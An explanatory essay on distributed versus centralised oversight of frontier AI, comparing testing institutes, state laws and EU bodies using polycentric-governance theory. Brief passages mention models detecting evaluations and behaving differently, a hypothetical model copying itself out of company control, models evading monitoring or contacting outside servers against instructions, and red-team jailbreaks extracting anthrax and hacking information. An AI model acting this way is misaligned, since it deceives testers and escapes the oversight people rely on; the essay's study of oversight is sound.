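# Distributed oversight of frontier AI: does dividing it among many bodies improve what overseers know?

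## What overseers can know about a frontier AI system, and which bodies oversee it

A frontier AI system is a model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time, or a product that runs on such a model. A few companies, the developers, train these models. Overseers are the public bodies that test, regulate or investigate them, whether or not they can force a developer to answer. By the end of 2026, overseers included three American states, government testing institutes in Washington and London, an office of the European Commission, national authorities across the European Union, and the regulators of sectors such as banking. Distributed oversight means this division of the work by level of government or by sector. People disagree about whether it leaves overseers knowing more than a single body would, or mainly produces duplicated work, delay and agencies that withhold information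 from one another.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model in March and plans to release it in May. Its engineers already use the model to write code inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment. Testers in London and the US National Security Agency (NSA) want to know whether the model could help someone break into a power company's network. An official in Sacramento wants to know what the developer concluded about that risk, and a bank supervisor wants to know what the model will do once a bank connects it to customers' accounts. All of them have to ask the developer, because it holds the model, the test results and the logs of what the model has done so far.

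Regulators in most industries depend less on the companies they oversee than AI regulators do. The legal scholar Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart, and use published physics or biology to predict how it will behave. Companies keep the most advanced AI models on their own servers, protected by trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements. Outside researchers cannot rebuild these models, and no one has the science to predict their behaviour from their design. Hadfield gives the example of a model that researchers trained further on insecure computer code. It then recommended a hitman to users unhappy with their spouses, and nobody knows why. She concludes that most of what governments know is what the companies have chosen to tell them.

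### Five kinds of information

An overseer can ask for access to the model, to set it tasks and watch what it does. Before release, developers mostly grant this access by voluntary agreement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. A tester with an ordinary customer account can examine any released model, but when the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester learns only that the refusal works. To find out what the model could do for someone who got around the refusal, the tester needs a version without that safeguard.

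Overseers with access to a model can still misjudge it. The developer may grant access late or change the model between testing and release, and testers may not find the instructions or tools that bring out its full ability. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to measure and disclose this "evaluation awareness", among other things.

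Evaluation results, meaning the developer's own test scores and conclusions, are much easier to get. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that before each release, developers must publish a report summarising the model's capabilities and the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments. However, an overseer relying on these results also relies on the developer's choice of tests. Even a well-chosen test becomes less informative as models improve. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, as signs of how far a model can automate AI research. They concede that both are hard to run reliably, and that the best models may be near the top of the scale, where a higher score means little.

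Internal documents include training records, security reviews, risk assessments and logs of what employees did with the model. They matter most for overseeing internal deployment, which outsiders can't observe by using a product. An overseer can legally demand information about internal deployment. The California Legislature required large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries can cover only what the developer has assessed. Charnock and colleagues note that the summaries are quarterly, and that neither California's law nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies what information about internal deployment they should contain.

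Some developers share internal information voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, gave the private evaluator METR existing internal materials for a review of sabotage risk and answered its questions in writing and in conversation. Whistleblowers may be the only source for a document that the developer would rather not produce and the overseer does not know to ask for. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal whistleblower provisions among Illinois's additions to the common template. But a whistleblower usually sees only one part of a company, and an overseer cannot count on anyone coming forward.

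Overseers also cannot learn everything from documents, because some flaws are found only by testing the system. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He would presumably not have found them by reading the company's files, because the company did not yet know about them.

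Incident reports are notices that a system has caused serious harm or come close to it. In California, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report contains only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether internal use of a model was involved. Members of the public may also file one. The difficulty is that a developer must first notice the event and judge that it meets the legal definition. In Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so for a company with poor monitoring it may never start.

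Finally, evidence from use includes hospital error logs, bank complaints files and inspectors' own trials of products on sale. Authorities obtain it by questioning the firms they supervise. It shows actual harm, which a laboratory test can only estimate, but it tends to arrive in fragments and after the harm has occurred. If a bank's AI assistant gives customers bad advice, the fault may lie in the model, the bank's instructions to it or the data the bank supplied, and the bank may be unable to tell which. Hadfield observes that this mattered less before 2022, when most AI consisted of narrow tools that an identifiable business built into an identifiable product.

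Access to a model, evaluation results and internal documents mostly provide model-level information, which covers capabilities, safeguards and training. Evidence from use provides use-level information, which covers what a model does in one setting. An incident report can contain either kind.

### The bodies and their powers

The national testing institutes are new. Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted the first global summit on AI safety. The United States announced its own institute that same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), who give this history in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, count seven jurisdictions with something similar by late 2024. Britain's institute had around £100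 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. All three early institutes were technical government bodies that worked on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues think a specialist body makes sense because the leading models change so fast, while existing agencies are better placed to handle AI's effects in their own sectors. Critics were already complaining that the institutes duplicated older bodies and were too close to the industry.

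The British institute is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the Trump administration turned the American one into CAISI in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with all five major American developers.

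A second federal channel opened a month later. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains Executive Order 14409, under which the NSA's director uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order authorises no compulsory licence, but developers may feel pressure to take part. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a source who said the scheme relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary in name only. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this is true, because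 the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September.

The US federal government may have stronger oversight powers that it has not yet used. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) listed the Defense Production Act and the export-control rules among the most promising existing bases for federal oversight, but judged that a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation. Congress had not passed any by 1 December 2026, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the main House bill as still under revision. Most of the explicit reporting duties in the US therefore come from state law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends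 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted that none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had been a statute.

The EU divides oversight by law. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities check AI systems on sale in their countries. A separate authority may do the checking in fields such as finance. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries out of 27.

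Sector regulators have the oldest powers but the least direct view of frontier AI systems. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, registers medical devices, some of which contain AI. Sector regulators can question the device makers or banks they oversee, but the company that trained the underlying model may be a supplier to one of those companies' suppliers. International bodies have even less power. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has no regulatory powers to draw on because its member institutes mostly lack them at home.

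| Overseer | What it may obtain | Can it compel this? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an imminent emergency; summaries of internal-use risk; published pre-release reports | Yes, with civil penalties | Brookings; California Legislature |
| New York | Incident reports within 72 hours; disclosures on a template close to California's | Yes, from January 2027 | Skadden; Davis Wright Tremaine |
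| Illinois | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use risk; redacted reports of independent audits | Yes, by statute | Skadden |
| CAISI | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No | NIST |
| NSA and partner agencies | Covered frontier models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | No, at least formally | Federal Register |
| UK AISI | Models and non-public safeguards that developers agree to share | No | Araujo and colleagues; Charnock and colleagues |
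| EU AI Office | Information about general-purpose models, including evaluations and risk assessments of the riskiest | Yes | Marcelin |
| EU national authorities | Documents about AI systems on their market; their own evaluations of those systems | Yes, with fines | Marcelin |
| Sector regulators | Evidence from use | Usually from the firm they supervise, seldom from the developer | Marcelin; Hadfield |
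| International bodies | What their members choose to share | No | Araujo and colleagues |

In the United States and Britain, the bodies that examine unreleased models depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. Other bodies can require developers to provide access, but mostly receive documents. The European AI Office comes closest to combining the two roles. It enforces binding rules, and Araujo and colleagues noted when it was new that it treats model evaluation as a core activity.

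### Four tests of better knowledge, and the cost of coordination

How well overseers understand frontier AI systems depends on how much their information covers, how accurate it is, how quickly they get it, and whether the body that can act has it. Having more reports in more offices does not necessarily improve that understanding.

Coverage is the share of frontier models, and of the important facts about each, that at least one overseer has seen. Measuring it requires a list of existing models. Hadfield found no US register of frontier models, so outsiders may not know that a model exists if a company uses it only internally.

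Accuracy means that overseers' beliefs about a model are true. Overseers can miss a dangerous ability or report one that the model lacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises concerns about accuracy at the NSA, which sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch a mistake.

How quickly overseers need information depends on the decision they have to make. A report 15 days after an incident may be soon enough for a legislature revising a law but too late for a hospital still running the faulty system. A test in the month before release is late if the developer's staff have already used the model for half a year. Faster reports can also be less accurate, because a company that reports within 72 hours may not yet know what went wrong.

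The remaining test is whether information reaches a body that can act on it. A testing institute may discover a serious flaw but have no power to order a fix, while a regulator with that power never learns of it. California's law allows state officials to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not require them to, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It can be unclear whether sharing across borders is even allowed. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed whether the unpublished federal framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A government can also have the power to act when developers have no duty to inform it. In June 2026 the federal government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a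 move the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic.

Any gain on these tests has to be weighed against coordination cost, meaning the extra time, staff, delay and risk of leaks that arise because several bodies must deal with one another and with the same developer. It excludes burdens that a single overseer would also impose, such as taking up engineers' hours and holding up releases. If one incident qualifies under all three state laws, for example, the developer must notify at least four offices (Illinois alone has two) on two different deadlines. The coordination cost is whatever this takes beyond a single report to a single office. That may be a lot of lawyers' time, or very little if all the offices accept the same form.

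The risk of leaks is harder to measure. Each additional agency that holds a model without safeguards, or a description of how to defeat them, is another place a thief could steal it from. Agencies reasonably restrict who may see such material, but this can keep it from a regulator who needs it. Coordination may therefore leave overseers knowing less, and counting staff hours doesn't measure that loss.

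## The case for several overlapping overseers

People who favour several overlapping overseers accept the extra work of coordination because they expect overlap to produce better knowledge. Much of their reasoning comes from an old dispute about American local government. Reformers wanted to merge each metropolitan area's many cities and districts into one authority because they assumed that overlapping jurisdictions duplicated services and that duplication was waste.

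Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) disagreed. They called the single authority "Gargantua" and granted that it would be the right size for running an airport or importing water. But they expected its complex channels of communication to make it slow to respond to smaller problems. Residents might wait two or three years for a new pavement, even if they were paying for it themselves. Ostrom and his colleagues defended what they called a polycentric political system, in which many centres of decision-making are formally independent of one another.

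Duplication can be less common than it looks. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, pointed out that the FBI does not necessarily duplicate the work of local police, because agencies can offer similar but distinct services to different communities. He thought a polycentric system works well only if its units of government match the size of the problems they handle, can cooperate when they all stand to gain, and have some means of settling their conflicts. He also admitted that the 1961 article had neglected the general system of rules that independent bodies need to share. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, include such rules in their definition.

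Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes AI governance as already polycentric, because many bodies have overlapping responsibilities and none has the final say. It is less clear whether it meets Vincent Ostrom's conditions. People all over the world use models trained in California, so no single state is the right size to deal with everything a model might do. Overseers cooperate, but often only by voluntary agreement. No court or agency has authority over the American states, the federal government and the European Union together, so nobody could settle a dispute among all of them.

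### What the field studies showed about information

The 1961 article drew on the Los Angeles area, where new cities such as Lakewood bought their services from the county or from other suppliers. The county priced policing by the unit, with each unit being one patrol car on continuous duty and its support services. City officials could see what they were paying for and compare it with the alternatives. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren thought such comparisons would push agencies to improve, as long as information about the agencies' performance was public.

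They also noticed that local officials who feared a higher level of government would take over their work tended to suppress information about their disagreements and negotiate in secret. Two AI testing institutes might do the same if a public disagreement would give politicians a reason to merge them.

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues did fieldwork in police departments across the United States. According to *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016), their findings in favour of community policing undermined the popular belief that only consolidated services could be effective. But the article also reports that later research found community policing generally ineffective, and it attributes the poor results to the strategic interplay between federal, state and local forces. Overlapping agencies change one another's incentives, which is easy to miss when studying each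 agency alone.

Her other main evidence, on shared natural resources, came from a review of case studies, field comparisons and laboratory experiments, which she summarised in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Elinor Ostrom, 2009). A surprisingly large number of people cooperated, although the conventional theory predicted that nobody would hold back from overusing a resource unless an outside authority forced them to. She also assumed that people learn more accurate information as they deal with one another, especially under rules that give them fast and accurate feedback.

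This research is indirect evidence about AI oversight. The police research was about how well residents were served, and the resource research was about cooperation. Neither measured how much several agencies can find out from a company that has reasons to withhold information. The studies make it more plausible that independent bodies can work without a single head, but the claim that they would also know more about frontier AI needs a separate argument.

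### Different questions and second opinions

Agencies look for the problems their legal mandates cover. New York City, for example, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). The NSA tests frontier models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The same model could be running inside the hiring tool and undergoing the NSA's tests, and neither examination would reveal what the other was designed to find. A single overseer could in principle do both, but with one budget and one set of priorities, it would probably give less attention to unfair hiring than to attacks on power stations.

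This argument assumes that overseers with different mandates ask different questions. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites an MIT mapping project which found that regulatory attention was concentrated late in the life of AI systems, when companies are already deploying and operating them. If a dozen agencies all start then, they may all miss decisions the developer made during training. Some harms also fall under more than one mandate. If a cyberattack disabled a research laboratory's biosafety controls, the cybersecurity agency and the health regulator might each assume that the other was dealing with it.

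A second overseer can also help when it asks the same question as the first, provided it runs its own tests rather than only reading the first one's report. Suppose CAISI tests a model with poorly chosen software tools and concludes that the model cannot find flaws in the control systems of a water plant. UK AISI then gives the same model better tools, and it finds several. Without the second test, the mistake might not be discovered until somebody attacked a water plant. How often a second tester catches such mistakes depends on how differently the two institutes work, since testers who share a method are likely to share its mistakes.

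Someone also has to notice the disagreement and resolve it. When southern California cities that pumped water from the same underground basins came into conflict, they went to the state courts. A court would be little help in deciding which of two institutes had measured a model correctly. The institutes would have to exchange methods and rerun each other's tests, which they could do only if their governments allowed it and the developer kept the same version of the model available.

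### Capture and political control

A regulator may stop looking into something because it has been captured, meaning it has come to serve the companies it oversees, or because the government orders it to stop. If it is the only overseer, nobody else is in a position to find what it has stopped looking for.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues draw on James Madison, one of the main designers of the US constitution, who wanted to divide power so that no one could hold all of it. They would keep some functions central, including oversight by independent bodies that can subpoena evidence. Other powers would go to local communities, which could refuse to have an AI system deployed in their area. They want enough central direction to keep oversight coherent and enough variety to stop anyone from capturing all of it.

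In January 2025, for example, Faveri and colleagues recount that the new Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and asked federal agencies to rescind what they had done under it. Biden's order had required NIST, the standards agency that houses the American testing institute, to write guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI. Officials in London, Brussels and Sacramento did not have to follow the new instructions, and California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law eight months later.

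However, adding agencies does not always add protection. CAISI and the NSA are separate bodies, but both answer to the president, so having both does not guard against pressure from the White House. The states are more independent, but Congress can override their laws.

Dividing oversight gives less protection against the companies. Gasser observes that industry groups often lobby for the same approaches in several jurisdictions. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford lobbyists in every important capital, while a small state agency may have nobody who can check their claims. Faveri and colleagues mention a related danger, that international firms will shop around for the most convenient regulator. This is easiest where testing is voluntary, because a developer can offer its model to the least demanding institute.

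### Learning from different rules

In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory, trying new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Americans have called the states "laboratories of democracy" ever since. Elinor Ostrom made a similar argument about climate policy, where governments had spent decades failing to agree on a global solution. She thought that without many attempts at different scales, nobody would learn which combinations of measures worked. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* develops her argument into six advantages, including mutual learning through experimentation and greater robustness.

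Letting everyone try something different does not by itself produce knowledge. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin described a more organised version, which they called experimentalist governance and found in many areas of EU policy. Central and local bodies first agree on broad goals and ways to measure progress. The local bodies then pursue the goals by their own methods. In exchange, they regularly report their results and have their peers compare them with the results of other methods. Everyone then uses the comparison to revise the goals, measures and rules, and the cycle repeats.

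Britain and the EU could agree to follow the same ten frontier models for a year, with UK AISI relying on voluntary access and the EU's AI Office on its legal powers. Each would record when it first examined each model, what the developer refused to provide, and which serious flaws it found. At the end they would have some evidence on whether legal powers produce better information than voluntary access, or whether developers hand over only the minimum when compelled. A single overseer with a single set of rules could not run this comparison. The comparison would be rough, because a developer's behaviour towards one overseer might depend on what it had already given the other.

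Governments tend to skip agreeing on measures. By January 2025, about thirteen American states had executive orders on AI, mostly about its use by state governments. Faveri and colleagues cite the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, as finding that these orders did not define AI consistently. That would make it hard to tell which of these experiments had succeeded. The United States and the EU tried to avoid this problem through their joint Trade and Technology Council, where, according to Gasser, they committed to work towards common terminology and a shared store of metrics and methods.

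Lawmakers learn from one another even without such arrangements. Gasser describes this "cross-pollination" as happening through conferences, committees and direct contact. Members of the US Congress, for instance, talked to one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act. But this mostly spreads knowledge about how to write rules. A legislator may get a good idea for a reporting duty without learning anything new about what the latest model can do.

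Overseers can learn from trying different rules, but the variety also makes compliance harder. Faveri and colleagues explain that a body writing new rules must choose between copying existing ones and inventing its own. New rules may be better, but they leave companies less sure of what applies to them. Copied rules are easier to follow, but they entrench the original's flaws. The states' different deadlines for incident reports therefore burden developers, and they could be a useful experiment only if somebody compares the reports.

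### Coordination without a global authority

Overseers may need common rules and measures, but Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, thinks that negotiating a global agreement first would take too long. Governments that regard each other as rivals are reluctant to share their assessments of AI systems or their own vulnerabilities, and both states and companies have reasons to hide what their systems can do. He calls global coordination "unrealistic under current conditions" and polycentric governance a viable alternative.

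His main concern is what happens after something has gone wrong. In their published safety policies, the largest developers state which dangerous capabilities would make them add safeguards or withhold a model. They say much less about how they would respond if the safeguards failed, and the other organisations involved would not know what to expect. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of the company's control but fails to improve itself further. The developer, the cloud provider whose machines the model runs on and the government might all be discussing such a case for the first time while it was happening.

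Uncertainty of this kind can prevent cooperation even among people who want to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When they did not know exactly how much was enough, their contributions collapsed. Each player became less confident that the others would pay, and so had less reason to pay.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would then do, and what resources it had set aside. The public authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two organisations each waiting for the other to shut a system down. Organisations might also post a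 bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha suggests starting with national registries, bilateral arrangements such as one between the United States and Britain, or pilots in single sectors. Their rules could differ as long as their procedures were compatible enough to connect later.

Overseers would learn from the registry what other organisations intend to do, which they mostly don't know at present. They would learn little about the models themselves, since the registry involves no shared testing. Nobody has tried it on frontier AI, and Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or that companies might influence the choice of scenarios. He argues that an imperfect arrangement now is still better than a perfect one later, particularly if institutions need practice. This is a reasonable argument for building coordination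 from several places at once, but it does not show that several overseers would discover more than a single overseer would.

### When a few companies hold the facts

The most serious objection to applying the Ostroms' work to frontier AI is that information was more widely spread in the cases they wrote about. Elinor Ostrom wrote that millions of actors affect the atmosphere, and she thought it reasonable to assume that each knows its own immediate costs and benefits. In a fishery, the people on the boats see different parts of the water, so including more of them in decisions adds facts that nobody else had. With frontier AI, a handful of developers hold most of the model-level information, and an additional overseer may only receive the same documents as the others.

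The objection is much weaker for use-level information, which is scattered in much the way the original theory assumed. Thousands of banks, hospitals and schools see what AI systems do in their own settings, and the regulators who already deal with these institutions are well placed to collect their observations.

For model-level information, supporters of several overseers can reply that independent legal powers matter more when all of it comes from one source. A developer with a single overseer has to satisfy, mislead or outlast only that one. If several can compel answers, each under its own law and with its own penalties, one may keep pressing after another has given up. They can also compare what they receive. Suppose a developer sends California a summary stating that its internal use of a model poses little risk, while the evaluations it gives the AI Office show the model evading the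 company's monitoring. Either document might look unremarkable alone, but the discrepancy between them would give both overseers a reason to investigate.

This reply works only for overseers that can compel answers, which UK AISI and CAISI cannot, and that are free to share what they receive. Even then, a careful developer can send them all the same misleading account. Legal demands also cannot uncover a flaw the developer has not found, so at least some overseers need to be able to test models too.

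Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also warn, based on the experience of large organisations, that committees can multiply while decisions stall. They want small central bodies with real authority, and they accept that temporary centralisation may be necessary when AI capabilities advance rapidly and create risks for the whole system. This is a large concession, because capabilities have been advancing rapidly for as long as these overseers have existed.

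## The case for one main overseer

The opposite proposal is to make one public body responsible for examining frontier models. That body would test each model, receive the developer's reports and have the legal power to demand more. Other agencies would still regulate how banks or hospitals use AI, but they would not each examine the model itself. The EU's AI Office comes closest, since it alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Office will also oversee AI systems whose supplier trained the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. American industry groups want a single national standard too, but mainly to make compliance cheaper.

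### Too few people to divide

Testing a frontier model takes specialists who could earn far more at the company that made it. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Its red team, which simulates attacks, wrote an algorithm that sent one chatbot thousands of prompts until it explained how to make anthrax. The team also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. An agency with two such specialists can ask them for advice, but it can't run a testing programme like this.

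Public bodies also recruit from one another. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names Friederike Grosse-Holz as one of the Office's hiring successes. She joined its safety unit from the British institute, which lost the expert the Office gained.

Overseers that only read documents need experts as well. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argue that disclosure rules work only if agencies have the technical expertise to identify and verify the relevant information. If three American states each receive a developer's summary of its internal risks, all three need someone who can judge whether the reassurances in it are justified.

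Several bodies may also each have to pay to build tests. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that to carry out everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, CAISI would need $24.6 million a year to develop evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field. A good test can run for years before it needs a major update, so a second agency that builds its own version uses scarce engineers to repeat work already done. However, separate agencies could avoid much of this waste by sharing their tests.

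In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, to estimate how many people a public evaluator needs. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves where the risks are severe or uncertain, the company's claims are expensive to verify and the information is sensitive. They also counted the regulator's audit staff in seven of the regimes and scaled the number to a $25 billion AI industry, the estimated size of the US industry at the time.

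| What the regulator audits | Audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical staff | Access to company information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% | On demand |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% | On suspicion |
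| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% | Limited |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% | Limited |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% | On suspicion |

About 1,800 people audit an American aircraft industry with revenues of $63 billion, or 29 for each billion. Applying that ratio to AI's revenue gives roughly 720 auditors. The nuclear estimate is much less reliable, because it multiplies a team of about 40 by more than 40. Stein and colleagues call these numbers rough first approximations and concede that an industry's revenue need not match its demand for audits. They also did not measure whether the regimes worked. They conclude that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of auditors if AI turns out to be as critical as nuclear power or aviation.

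They would also need more access than most have now. For the most demanding tests, Stein and colleagues want evaluators to have white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings, or at least a level of access between that and an ordinary customer's. They also want evaluators to have access to the developer's facilities and security systems.

No existing body is that large. The New York Times puts the UK's AI Security Institute at roughly 100 employees, though the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff alone. The EU AI Office has over 140 people, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. Politis counted 71 people in that unit and the regulation and compliance unit combined, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the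 EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the European think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisors of general-purpose models by 2030.

CAISI is probably the smallest. The Institute for Progress put CAISI's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan, and the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. That would pay for 43 people if CAISI bought no computing power and employed no managers. The institute estimated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million, and one able to do all its tasks $84 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* shows a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, which would cover the minimal version.

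A single test can occupy much of such a workforce. Stein and colleagues estimate that, in the years after 2024, running a standard set of questions will take one to three people a week. Having experts attack a model over a long period, or building the tools that draw out its full ability, will take 10 to 100 people a month. If each of these larger tests took 10 people, UK AISI could run about ten at once if its staff did nothing else, and an agency with eight specialists could not run any.

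This is good evidence against spreading testers across many small offices, but weaker evidence for merging the larger institutes. A merger would not by itself raise public salaries, and a British specialist with a security clearance might not want a job in Washington or be eligible for one. Stein and colleagues would also leave some work to private auditors under public supervision, who they think could review company governance and run simple model tests. This would free public staff for tests that need deep access.

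### Candour and a single file

A developer has less reason to be frank when it does not know who will read its answer. UK AISI tells companies privately how it defeated their safeguards, and the head of its red team told The New York Times that the companies try to fix the faults and report back. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. If a company expected the same details to reach regulators in several states and a committee of Congress, it might be less willing to give the testers access.

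Secrecy can also protect the tests. Stein and colleagues point out that sensitive test results might leak into the training data for later models. A model trained on that data may then do well on the tests because it has seen the answers. Such leaks are easier to prevent when fewer offices hold the material.

But UK AISI cannot fine anyone, and some of the companies' openness may depend on that. Companies would trust a main overseer less if it both tested models and punished developers. Even with the companies' trust, the institute's researchers still receive no information about how companies train the leading models. An overseer with legal powers could demand training records, but companies might then give it only what the law requires.

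A single overseer should also find it easier to connect scattered signs of trouble. The AI Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, for the public and businesses, and for companies that build products on another company's model. Suppose a whistleblower reports that a developer cut short a safety test. A month later, a company using the model complains that it sometimes connects to outside servers against instructions, and the Office's own testers remember a similar failure that they had blamed on faulty equipment. None of these would justify an investigation alone, but an analyst with access to all three would have good reason to start one.

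Suppose the whistleblower had gone to California, the company had reported to a Spanish authority, and the testers' note had been filed in London. Someone would have to suspect a connection before asking the others about it, and the others would need permission to answer. A single overseer would already have all three pieces of information, though the developer would also no longer have to keep its accounts to several bodies consistent.

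Reports are useful only if people have time to read them. The Institute for Progress notes that evaluators must go through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to tell whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. A single body that receives every report but has too few staff to read them could miss a warning that a less busy agency would have noticed. Holding every report would also make it a very attractive target for thieves.

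### Knowing whose job it is

Agencies may do less when they believe another agency is already watching, and some tasks may be assigned to nobody. The American government's response to Mythos may be an example. Anthropic withheld this model from the public because of its ability to find security flaws, and released it only to selected users. According to the Institute for Progress, in the days after that release the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the agency that defends power, water and other critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. The think tank blames a lack of expert capacity. It also seems that no agency had the job of making sure the others got what they needed.

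In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) describe an older case in which each body did its own job and the result was still bad. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No treaty body had to defer to the UN Environment Programme when their work overlapped, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree on an amendment that resolved the conflict.

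With one main overseer, a legislature knows whom to question when something goes wrong. A law that clearly divides responsibilities among several agencies could achieve the same for the risks its drafters foresee. Having one main overseer helps more with new risks that would fall outside each of those agencies' mandates, provided its own mandate is broad enough to include them.

### What the history of international institutions suggests

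Three years before any government had an AI testing institute, Cihon and colleagues asked whether the world should have a single institution for AI. They compared international bodies for trade, the environment, labour and weapons, and grouped the arguments into six considerations. Two favour centralisation, two count against it, and two depend on how governments design the institution.

One argument for a single main overseer is that it would have more political power. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided measures that might conflict with its rules. Such power mainly helps in making rules, but it can also help an overseer force a reluctant company to open its files. Cihon and colleagues add that a powerful institution could act more quickly on forecasts of where the technology is going.

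Efficiency and participation also favour one main overseer, and both directly affect what overseers know. Separate organisations each have to hire machine-learning experts, who are in high demand. They also hold separate meetings, which poorer countries and campaign groups cannot afford to attend. Some of those absent may have seen harms that nobody in the room knows about.

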